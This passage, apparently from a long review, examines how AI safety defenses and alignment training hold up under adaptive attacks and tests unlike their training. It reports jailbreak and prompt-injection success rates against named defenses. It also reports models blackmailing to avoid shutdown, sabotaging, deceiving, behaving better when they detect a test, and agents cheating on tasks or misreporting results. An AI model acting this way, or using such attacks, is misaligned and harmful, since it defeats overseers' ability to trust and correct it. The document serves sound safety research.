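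Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attackers with a lot of computing power. Their automated attacks generated prompts, scored how close each came to succeeding, and used the scores to generate better ones. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. For each defense, they chose the method they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none merely exploited the grader. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

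Few of the published figures include the same adaptive attack on an undefended model, so most of them don't directly measure how much a defense helps. They do set an upper bound. If an attack succeeds 96% of the time against a defended model, the defense lowers that attack's success rate by at most 4 percentage points, because the rate without the defense cannot exceed 100%.

| Defense | Approach | Success of adaptive attack | Largest possible benefit in points |
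|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Changes to the prompt | above 95% | under 5 |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on known attacks | 96% | 4 |
| Circuit Breakers | Training on known attacks | 100% | 0 |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate classifier | above 90% | under 10 |
| PIGuard | Separate classifier | 71% | 29 |
| MELON | Hidden second run of the model | 95% | 5 |

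The 95% attack success rate against MELON is for an attacker who knew exactly how the defense worked. An attacker without that knowledge succeeded 76% of the time, so MELON may have lowered the success rate by up to 24 points in that case.

The results for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are close to an ideal comparison of one defense under two tests. On the same benchmark, Nasr and colleagues measured attack success rates as low as 1% with the standard fixed attacks and above 95% with their own attacks. The low figure was accurate for the fixed attacks, since the researchers could reproduce it. Chance and selective reporting cannot plausibly explain much of a gap this large.

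People did even better than the automated methods. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively broke all of them. A scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded, so the result shows that a large group of motivated people could get past each defense, but it gives little evidence of how likely any one of them was to succeed.

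Nasr and colleagues say they were not trying to measure how much harder each defense made the attacker's job. As the earlier calculation for repeated attempts showed, a defense can multiply the attacker's work by ten and still fail almost every time if the attacker has enough tries. An attack success rate of 96% is therefore compatible with a real delay or with none.

### A low average with one severe weakness

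A model can also resist most attacks but fail badly against one that wasn't designed to target it. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to turn published papers into 30 working attacks, then ran all of them on 10 models with the same requests and the same grader. The attacks had the lowest average success rate against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, at 9.13%, and 15 of them never succeeded against it. But one attack succeeded 82% of the time, and another 51%. Against GPT-5.1, the average success rate was 29.5%, and individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%.

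The average attack success rate depends heavily on which attacks the researchers include. Adding ten attacks that always failed would lower GPT-OSS-120B's average from 9% to about 7% without making the model safer. The highest success rate cannot fall as researchers add attacks, and an attacker who has seen the results would choose the attack that achieved it.

The most effective attack also differs between models. The one that succeeded 94% of the time against GPT-5.1 never succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B. A developer who tested only that attack would have ranked the two models correctly, but would have greatly overestimated the gap between their averages and found none of GPT-OSS-120B's weaknesses.

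Fang and colleagues also found that published attack success rates did not shrink, on average, when they reproduced the attacks. The reproduced rates averaged 0.26 percentage points higher than the originals, with a typical difference of 5.7 points in either direction. This is limited evidence that the original rates were accurate, because the reproductions used the original papers' graders where feasible and so would have repeated those graders' errors. Fang and colleagues also gave an extra round of repairs to attacks that fell more than 10 points short, but not to those that overshot, which would tend to push the average up.

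The results show how much the apparent success of refusal training can vary with the attack. They do not measure how much the training helped, because none of the 10 models was also tested without safety training. If the undefended models would have failed every time, refusal training would have lowered the failure rate by 91 percentage points on average, but by only 18 points under the strongest attack.

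### A defense that survived thousands of hours of attack

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have lost much less effectiveness under hard testing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of classifiers that guard a language model. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and uses a language model to generate training examples from it in many styles and languages. One classifier checks the user's input, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

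The aim was to block universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues argue that these are the most dangerous kind of jailbreak for a non-expert to have, because a non-expert would need reliable help with many separate steps and could not recognize a wrong answer.

Researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype defense and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got answers to more than six in similar detail to the unguarded model's. Participants did extract some harmful information.

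One report seemed at first to succeed on all ten questions, but this was because a fault in the surrounding software let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. This is a failure of fidelity, because the classifier worked but the system did not act on its decision in time. A user would still have received the harmful text.

The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues built an improved version and tested it with automated attacks held out from its training. The model refused over 95% of these attacks with the classifiers and 14% without them, a benefit of more than 81 percentage points. The improved version raised the refusal rate on ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

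Combining these results can overstate the evidence for the defense. People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, but it was too restrictive for everyday use. The improved version was practical, but its 95% figure comes from automated attacks that did not adapt to it. Anthropic also designed the defense, tested it and reported the results itself, which is the situation Rossi excluded from his Iron Law.

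Later results are mixed but mostly favorable. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty program found one universal jailbreak against the first-generation system. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) then put a successor through more than 1,700 hours of human testing. No attack got answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. The successor was also practical to deploy, since it refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and cost one fortieth as much to run as the baseline classifier.

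The contrast with the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke arises partly because the two tests measured different things. Their attackers could choose a new prompt for each target, while Anthropic's had to find one strategy that worked on all the questions. Participants who got only some of the answers therefore count as failures in Anthropic's test but might count as partial successes in the other. Anthropic's attackers also had limited time and a capped reward. Anthropic's results support the narrower conclusion that these classifiers make reliable, wide-ranging misuse, the harm they were built to prevent, much harder.

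### Ordinary users and determined attackers

One objection to tests with nearly unlimited attackers is that few real users behave like them. Most people never attack a model, and many who do copy an old trick and give up when it fails. A defense that stops those people is useful even if experts can get around it. Nasr and colleagues accept this for classifiers, which they call limited but useful because they can block unsophisticated attacks.

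Nasr and colleagues base their case for using strong attackers on computer security, where researchers assume that an attacker knows a system's design and has plenty of computing power. A determined attacker will look for the weakest point, so performance against typical attacks is a poor guide to whether that attacker will succeed. Nasr and colleagues accept that some systems are secure because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has, but they do not extend this to a defense that an attacker can beat in a day on ordinary rented hardware.

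Both positions can be right about the same defense, because they weight failures differently. Suppose people make 100,000 attempts to get forbidden help, 99,900 of them casual and 100 by determined attackers. A filter cuts the success rate from 10% to 1% for casual attempts and from 100% to 96% for determined attackers. Successful attempts fall from 10,090 to 1,095, a reduction of 89%. But if each success by a determined attacker does 1,000 times as much harm as a casual success, total harm falls by only 12%.

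The first calculation suits minor harms spread over many users, such as insults or crude scams, while the second suits rare and catastrophic harms, such as help with a weapon. The attack studies measure success rates, but not how many attackers are determined or how much more harm those attackers do, and the answer depends heavily on both.

Casual and determined attackers are also less distinct than they are in the example. Souly and colleagues collected some of their attacks from social media, where anyone could copy them. Fang and colleagues built agents that took an average of 28 minutes to turn a research paper into a working attack. Once an expert has published a method, a casual user may come close to the expert's success rate with almost no effort.

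Other features of deployed systems favor the defender. Beyer and colleagues note that an attack that sends many similar prompts creates a suspicious pattern, which a company could detect and filter out. A test that allows unlimited queries leaves out this protection, as well as the chance that the company will close the attacker's account or fix the weakness.

Tests could serve both purposes if researchers reported attack success rates at several budgets, with and without the defense. Beyer and colleagues already recommend comparing attacks at the same budget or at the same success rate. A defense that raises the time a successful attack takes from one hour to a thousand hours would look useless in a test with no time limit and nearly perfect in a test that stopped after a day.

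## Alignment training on tests it was not built for

Alignment training is more ambitious than a jailbreak defense because it aims to make a model honest, or unwilling to sabotage its users, even in situations nobody listed in advance. The strength of the evidence that it works therefore depends heavily on how much the test differs from the training.

### Near and distant held-out tests

Suppose a developer writes 1,000 scenarios that tempt a model to lie, trains the model on 900 of them and tests it on the other 100. This held-out test would expose a model that had only memorized its training scenarios. But all 1,000 scenarios share an author, a format and a type of temptation, so a model could pass by learning how to respond to that type alone. Researchers call this an in-distribution test. An out-of-distribution test differs more from the training scenarios. It might change the topic,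 replace a conversation with a task that uses software tools, or look for a different kind of misbehavior.

Training on cases like the test can improve the score while hardly changing the model's behavior elsewhere. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the situations that give it an opportunity, and at the same rate on a blackmail test that represents 1% of those situations. If training on blackmail scenarios eliminates blackmail and changes nothing else, the rate on the test falls to zero, but the overall rate falls only to 19.8%. A method that cut misbehavior by a quarter everywhere would lower both rates to 15%. It would look much worse on the test, although it would prevent 25 times as much misbehavior.

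Training on such cases also makes the test less informative. The blackmail score was a fair guide to the model's general behavior before the training, but afterwards it measures only blackmail. School tests written by a teaching program's own researchers have a similar weakness when they match the lessons too closely.

### Training against a blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behavior out of Anthropic's Claude models. Its main test averaged results from three honeypots, which are scenarios that give a model both a motive and an opportunity to misbehave. In these, a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet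 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

To reduce the misbehavior, the researchers first used Claude to write tens of thousands of honeypots and fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not misbehave. Misbehavior fell only to 15%, even though the training situations were much like the test.

They then generated new answers to the same kind of scenario with an added instruction, such as to act openly and respect established rules. They deleted the instruction before training the model on the answers, which more often discussed the ethics of the choice. Training on these answers cut misbehavior to about 3%. Increasing the training data from about 30 million to 85 million tokens (words or parts of words) cut it to about 1%.

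In another dataset, the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the AI gave careful advice. The AI took no autonomous action in these examples, yet training on 3 million tokens of them worked as well on the honeypots as 85 million tokens of honeypot training.

| Training data | Misbehavior on the honeypots |
|---|---|
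| None added | 22% |
| Honeypots, bait refused | 15% |
| Honeypots, with ethical reasoning | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewrite | 19% |

The two approaches differed on Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a much wider range of misbehavior. Kutasov and colleagues report that honeypot training did not reduce misalignment on held-out measures of this kind, but the model trained on advice had the best overall score on an older version of the assessment. A developer who looked only at the honeypots would have seen an improvement of about 20 percentage points from either dataset.

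The last row of the table suggests that making training data unlike the test is not enough. In the full procedure, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the advice data barely helped, although it was just as unlike the honeypots. Better reasoning in the answers seems to explain most of the improvement on the honeypots for both datasets. It is less clear why only one of them also improved results on the wider assessment.

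Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received honeypot training and had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from that training. This is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models differ in many other ways.

Anthropic also built the models, the training and the tests. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behavior that their tests miss. They did choose models whose initial training predated the publication of the blackmail scenario, so the models could not have read about it, but a model may still recognize that it is being tested even if the test is unfamiliar.

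### Misbehavior that appears only with a cue

A distant test can also reveal a problem by resembling the training data more closely than the standard test does. This happens with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behavior causes misbehavior on unrelated subjects. For example, a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may also give dangerous medical advice.

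In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three remedies, including diluting the bad data with good data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation, then asked eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. They repeated the questions with a system message telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as Python code. The message contains no harmful request, but it resembles the insecure-code training.

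| Model | Insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, with the coding cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

On the standard questions, diluting the insecure code appeared to solve the problem. When prompts contained the cue, cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered the misalignment rate by less than 3 percentage points for GPT-4o and by about 12 for GPT-4.1. If one real prompt in twenty contained such a cue, the GPT-4o model trained on 20% insecure code would give misaligned answers to about 1.1% of all prompts from those prompts alone, which is higher than its rate on the standard questions.

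Despite these results, the remedies may still be worth using for developers who know their limits. Dubiński and colleagues point out that the interventions also reduced misbehavior when the cues were present. The strongest example is adding good data afterwards. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o entirely on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. With the coding cue, the model gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time. This was about ten times as often as without the cue, but the model trained on 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers 25% of the time under the same cue. The later training therefore seems to have kept most of its benefit on the harder test.

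Inoculation prompting had less consistent results. In this method, the training examples include an instruction that makes the bad behavior seem requested or acceptable, so the model learns to link the behavior to the instruction. In one experiment, the training data included answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. When asked their name in the format used in those examples, models trained without inoculation identified themselves as Hitler 31% of the time. With inoculation, seven of ten models did so in at most 1% of answers. But when the test included the inoculation instruction, the rate was close to 100%.

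Ordinary users are unlikely to type that exact instruction, but a vaguely similar one, "When roleplaying, be funny!", produced the behavior at rates from 0% to 90% in different training runs. A differently worded inoculation instruction worked much better, and the behavior returned only with prompts very close to the original wording.

The experiments were small and artificial. The researchers also knew which cues to try because they had put the bad examples into the training data themselves, an advantage a company might lack. A developer who does not know that the training data contains insecure code has little reason to test answers formatted as Python.

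### Training on documents about good behavior

Some developers try to influence a model before they train it to hold conversations. In alignment midtraining, they continue the model's initial training on articles, stories and other documents that describe how an AI should behave. They hope these documents will shape the model's behavior in situations that later training does not cover.

Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not focus on blackmail. In separate experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards a model for good answers.

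OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a less successful attempt from March 2026. Researchers trained one copy of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing good actions, and another on the same number of documents about AIs choosing bad ones. A third copy received neither set. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

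The effect of the documents depended on how closely the test resembled them. On multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, the copy trained on good examples did best and the copy trained on bad examples did worst. On more varied chat tests, both copies did at least as well as the third, with little consistent difference between the two. On tests of agents carrying out tasks, the average scores of all three were statistically indistinguishable.

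The copy trained on bad examples is a valuable control because comparing only good documents with no documents would have suggested that the good examples had taught good behavior in chat. Bad examples worked about as well, so the benefit probably came from something else. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may have made alignment a more prominent topic for the model.

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues examined what happens when later training partly conflicts with documents a model was trained on earlier. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following the rules of a charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained the model GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both methods led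 to the same choice.

When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favor the cheapest crew over the charter, and the rate fell to 13%. Conflicting examples also lowered the preference for the cheapest crew from 92% to 46% in a model trained on documents about minimizing cost.

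In conversation, the two charter-trained models described and endorsed the charter about equally often. A test that asked them about their values would have missed the change in how they assigned crews.

The result is less surprising than the 2% figure makes it sound, because the other 98% of the examples fit both motives. All of the evidence in the fine-tuning data about which motive should win therefore favored cost over the charter. Baines and colleagues also tried a mixture with equal numbers of examples favoring each motive, and the midtrained preference still weakened.

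They also tested whether midtraining helps with rules that the fine-tuning examples leave out. The charter documents covered seven rules, but the examples demonstrated only five.

| Model | Rules tested | Compliance without charter documents | Compliance with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | Two undemonstrated rules | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Two undemonstrated rules | 26% | 37% |

Baines and colleagues describe this as weak generalization because the models still often broke the two undemonstrated rules. But midtraining raised compliance with those rules by 34 and 11 points. The models followed the five demonstrated rules about equally well with or without midtraining, because ordinary fine-tuning had already fixed those failures. Midtraining therefore had a larger benefit on the test that was further from the fine-tuning examples. This benefit was less reliable in a second invented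 setting, a fictional version of Python, where models followed the undemonstrated rules less often as fine-tuning proceeded.

The experiments used few model families and usually only one training run per condition. Baines and colleagues also expect that leading AI companies have more effective methods than the public ones they copied. Researchers at Anthropic found that midtraining followed by fine-tuning reduced misbehavior on out-of-distribution tests more than fine-tuning alone, at every amount of fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. The results are compatible if midtraining adds to the effect of later training toward the same behavior but does not withstand later training toward the opposite behavior.

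### Benefits that carried over

Some of the best evidence that safety interventions don't always look weaker under more rigorous evaluation comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. They compared the resulting model with one trained from the same starting point, with the same amount of computing power, on only the standard data.

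On held-out conversations designed to measure the same traits, the score rose from 0.406 to 0.607, or about 20 points on a 100-point scale. The trained model also did better on 44 of 53 independently built tests of deception, cheating, health advice and other behavior, with an average gain of 9.1 points across all 53. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

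The average gain was less than half the gain on OpenAI's own test. The tests have different scales and starting scores, and a model that already scores 95 out of 100 can gain at most 5 points, so the smaller average gain does not show that more than half of the benefit was illusory.

Two further experiments help explain the gains. In one, the researchers kept the added conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the chosen traits, and found no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests. This suggests the rewards mattered more than the topics of the conversations. In the other, they used only health conversations, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 other evaluations, with an average gain of 11.3 points across all 19.

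The benefit also grew when the researchers made the tests harder. On five health and mental health tests, the trained model averaged 0.455 and the comparison model 0.395, a difference of 6 points. When the researchers added a prompt telling both models to act like a bad medical adviser, the scores fell to about 0.336 and 0.144. The comparison model's score fell much further, so the difference rose to about 19 points. A developer who reported only the trained model's score could mistake that drop for a shrinking benefit.

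AI agents have also found training methods whose benefits carried over to tests the methods were not built for. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes a 2026 study at Anthropic in which teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes and planned the next attempt based on the score.

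The study's design made narrow success harder. For each problem, the agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. The score for each benchmark was the share of possible improvement achieved:

(trained model's score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. Because calculating it involves multiplying the shares together, a method could not succeed by doing well on some benchmarks while ignoring another. A method that achieved 80%, 80% and 0% of the possible improvement on three benchmarks would score zero, whereas the ordinary average would be 53%.

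Each problem had a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw. The one for jailbreaks was StrongREJECT. The one for prompt injection tested agents using software tools, unlike the benchmarks on which the agents had tried to improve scores. For each of the ten problems, the model trained with the top method scored better than the original model on the held-out benchmark. Gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also ran open-ended audits in which another model invented new scenarios, and the trained models did better for almost every problem and conversation length.

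When the agents optimized a single benchmark, the result did not generalize. This suggests that variety in the tests was important, although several overlapping benchmarks would have helped less than several different ones.

Alongside the improvements, scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The study's safeguards mostly failed to catch these drops. The researchers rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability, but their check on instruction-following could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points.

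Luck also affected the rankings. Each winning method was the best of roughly 150, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this inflates its score in their comparison with methods proposed by human researchers. Some agents deliberately exploited luck, and 26 of the 39 methods that the researchers classed as cheating simply retrained the same model in the hope of a better score. Neither the agents nor the researchers used the audits to choose methods, so the audit results are less exposed to this problem.

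Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. With its best method, the model's alignment score reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full training. But the agents had used the audit itself to guide their work, so this result is weaker evidence of generalization than the results from the smaller models.

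An earlier Anthropic study had less success outside its original task. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude agents look for ways to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. They measured how much of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels each method closed. The agents' best method closed 97% of the gap on held-out examples of the original task, which was to predict which chat answer people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four established methods, the best of which closed 23%.

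The best method closed 94% of the gap in checking mathematics but only 47% in checking code, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. Another of the agents' ideas worked on mathematics and failed on code. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems and gained only half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect they applied it poorly, since they tried only one way of extracting the strong model's preferences, so the trial is weak evidence that no benefit was possible.

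### One method with opposite effects

A method can also look weaker when researchers later test it on more kinds of behavior. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) studied techniques that train a model to give similar answers to related prompts. For example, a developer might ask a question with and without the user's opinion attached, then train the model to give the same answer both times. This should reduce sycophancy if the model's answer without the opinion is honest.

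Africa and Mani fine-tuned models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Of the two kinds with the largest effects, one trains a model to produce the same text for both versions of a prompt, and the other trains it to match its internal activity across the two versions. The table gives the average change in the misbehavior rate, in percentage points, over 20 runs in each case.

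| Misbehavior | Matching text | Matching internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Reliance on misleading patterns | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. If a developer had tested only for reward hacking, matching internal activity would have appeared to cut misbehavior by 55 points. A follow-up that averaged all four behaviors would have shown a reduction of only 11 points. Both figures would be accurate, but the average would hide a large benefit and a substantial harm. Matching internal activity increased sycophancy, and the increase was very unlikely to be chance, since the method reduced sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs. The increase from matching text was less certain, since that method reduced sycophancy in 7 of 20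 runs.

Earlier research had found that consistency training reduces sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the models' starting points. The earlier studies used ordinary aligned models, which usually answered honestly when the prompt left out the user's opinion. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so the answers used as training targets were often sycophantic too. Earlier training also mattered within their own experiments. After they made Llama models sycophantic, consistency training left sycophancy almost unchanged on average in those that developers had already trained to follow instructions (−0.2 points) but raised it by 19.8 points in those without that training.

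The study also shows why comparing retrained models only with models that got no further training can be misleading. Africa and Mani retrained models on the models' own most likely answers, with no consistency step. This alone lowered reward hacking by an average of 7.1 points and left sycophancy nearly unchanged. Some of the benefit credited to the milder consistency methods may therefore come from retraining models on their own answers.

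Alignment effects may vary across languages too, but the evidence is much weaker. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) simulated conversations among groups of ten AI agents and instructed some or all of them to refuse harmful activities and protect vulnerable people. The instructions appeared to reduce harmful group behavior in English but increase it in Japanese. In a larger experiment, they reportedly had the expected benefit in eight of 16 languages and either had no benefit or increased harm in the other eight.

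These results are hard to trust for several reasons. The study tested a prompt, so it provides little evidence about alignment training, and the prompt was in English whatever language the agents used. Fukui measured harm partly by counting sexual keywords, which could penalize an agent for naming abuse in order to object to it. The increase in Japanese also did not hold across all three model families tested. Fukui reports that the first experiment standardized scores separately within each condition and language. If that description is accurate, every group would average zero, which would erase the differences the experiment was meant to measure.

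## Deception mitigations when the model may know it is being tested

Deception mitigations are interventions meant to stop a model from misleading people, for example by hiding that it broke a rule or claiming to have finished a task it gave up on. They are harder to evaluate than most safety techniques because a model that recognizes a test may behave honestly only during the test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness." A model may write in its reasoning that it is being tested, or its awareness may be detectable only in its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. OpenAI reports that evaluation awareness has influenced alignment test results.

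Running the same prompts before and after training does not solve this problem, because training can change how often the model recognizes them as a test. If it does, the two versions of the model no longer face the same conditions.

### Three ways to lower a measured rate

Suppose a model deceives users in 20% of tempting situations that it takes to be real and in 4% of those it recognizes as tests. It recognizes a quarter of the test prompts, so its measured rate of deception is

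0.25 × 4% + 0.75 × 20% = 16%

Three very different kinds of training could each lower this figure to 5.6%:

- Training makes the model more honest and cuts both rates by 65%, to 7% and 1.4%.
- Training leaves both rates alone, but the model now recognizes 90% of the test prompts.
- Training teaches the model to mislead people by leaving out facts, while the grader counts only false statements. The model still deceives users in 16% of cases on the test.

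If the model never suspects that it is being tested in real use, its rate of deception in real use falls from 20% to 7% after the honesty training and stays at 20% after the other two. The honesty training thus reduces deception by 10.4 percentage points on the test and 13 points in real use. Evaluation awareness can hide part of a real benefit because a model that already behaves well on tests it recognizes has fewer failures left to prevent.

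Researchers can distinguish the three cases by changing the test and measuring the benefit again.

| What the training did | Benefit when the model no longer suspects a test | Benefit when graders count more kinds of deception |
|---|---|---|
| Made the model more honest | Persists or grows | Persists |
| Made it better at spotting tests | Mostly disappears | Persists |
| Moved the deception elsewhere | Persists on the original measure | Shrinks or disappears |

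*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that if a model can detect a signal that it is being tested and adjust its behavior accordingly, an aligned model and a merely compliant one can produce the same distribution of results on any finite set of behavioral tests. To show that such a model is possible, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small Llama model to comply perfectly whenever the prompt openly signaled an evaluation. The experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces such models. The proof also does not rule out that behavioral tests can catch real failures, or that evidence from inside the model can distinguish models that behave identically.

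### Suppressing the internal signs of a test

Anthropic has looked for such evidence by weakening a model's internal representation of being tested. Its researchers recorded a model's activations on pairs of sentences, such as one describing an AI being tested in a simulated conversation and one describing an AI talking to a user. They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a vector that roughly represents the difference between the sentences. They then inhibited this vector during automated audits in which another AI model played the user. As a control, they inhibited vectors from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

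Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers four evaluation-awareness vectors, only one of which had much effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers three, tested on an early version of the model. The table shows how each type of misbehavior changed when the researchers inhibited the most influential vector.

| Behavior in the audits | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
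|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with misuse by users | One of the two largest increases | Largest increase |
| Cooperation with harmful system messages | One of the two largest increases | Smaller increase |
| Unprompted deception of users | Smaller increase | Small increase |
| Self-preservation and power-seeking | Smaller increase | Limited effect |

For Mythos Preview, the increase in deception came from slightly higher scores, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Anthropic also tested Opus 4.6 separately for blackmail, research sabotage, framing someone for a crime, sycophancy and helping to mislead a user. All scores stayed near zero whichever vector the researchers inhibited.

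If the models behaved well on deception tests mainly because they knew they were being tested, suppressing that awareness should have revealed much more deception. These results are only moderate evidence against that explanation for the two models. On the blackmail test, inhibiting the vector nearly eliminated Opus 4.6's statements about being tested, but its activations still showed fairly high rates of awareness. The near-zero blackmail scores could also result from training on similar scenarios, which Kutasov and colleagues found can remove blackmail without improving behavior more widely.

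The increase in cooperation with misuse is ambiguous too. It may mean that Opus 4.6 would help with more harmful requests in real use than in Anthropic's tests. But Anthropic suggests that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse. A strange request for help with a weapon is suspicious whether it comes from a tester or a criminal. If the model would have the same suspicion in real use, removing that suspicion makes the audit less realistic.

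Neither experiment measures the effect of a deception mitigation, because each compares a model whose awareness was suppressed with different, unaltered models. With its awareness suppressed, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more than Claude Opus 4.5 but less than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mythos Preview with its awareness suppressed still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6. To measure a mitigation's effect, the researchers would have to test one model before and after the mitigation training, and compare how much its behavior changed with and without the same kind of vector inhibited in both versions.

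### Telling a model that it is being tested

An easier experiment is to change what the prompt says about testing. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Some prompts began with an extra line saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
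|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Improvement in points | 23 | 46 |

A developer who announced the test would have measured twice as much improvement as a developer who did not. The newer model still cheated less without the announcement, so better test recognition could explain the whole improvement only if the newer model also recognized the unannounced test more often than the older model did. That is quite possible, because the task was obviously artificial.

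The same post describes signs that cheating persisted where the usual measure missed it. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across a wider set of tempting tasks, compared with about 30% for the next best model. But in some runs that looked honest at first, it had misreported the numbers in its own code. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. The work took a couple of days and tested the announcement on a single task, and the post's author calls the findings very tentative.

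Beliefs about testing affect other companies' models too. *Why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's beliefs about oversight and the grader's capability causally affect whether it chooses to exploit a task's scoring. Such a model could pass a test with visible, competent supervision and behave worse on the same task without it.

### More realistic audits

Researchers can also make it harder for a model to recognize a test. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) supplied Petri, an automated auditing tool, with real instructions, software tools and code to show the tested model. Petri normally generates these itself.

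The realism win rate measures how often a judge model, given one audit transcript and one real transcript, mistakes the real one for the test. Perfectly realistic audits would score about 50%. Across five debugging scenarios, the real materials raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%.

Each scenario contained a software test that no honest fix could pass, along with an instruction not to change the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of cheating did not differ significantly between the more and less realistic audits. When Kissane and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for cheating, the rate rose slightly in the more realistic audits, but the estimate was very uncertain.

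This is evidence against a large effect of realism on cheating, but it leaves room for a moderate one. There were 50 audits in each condition. If the model cheated about half the time, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.5 × 0.5/50 + 0.5 × 0.5/50) = 0.10, or 10 points

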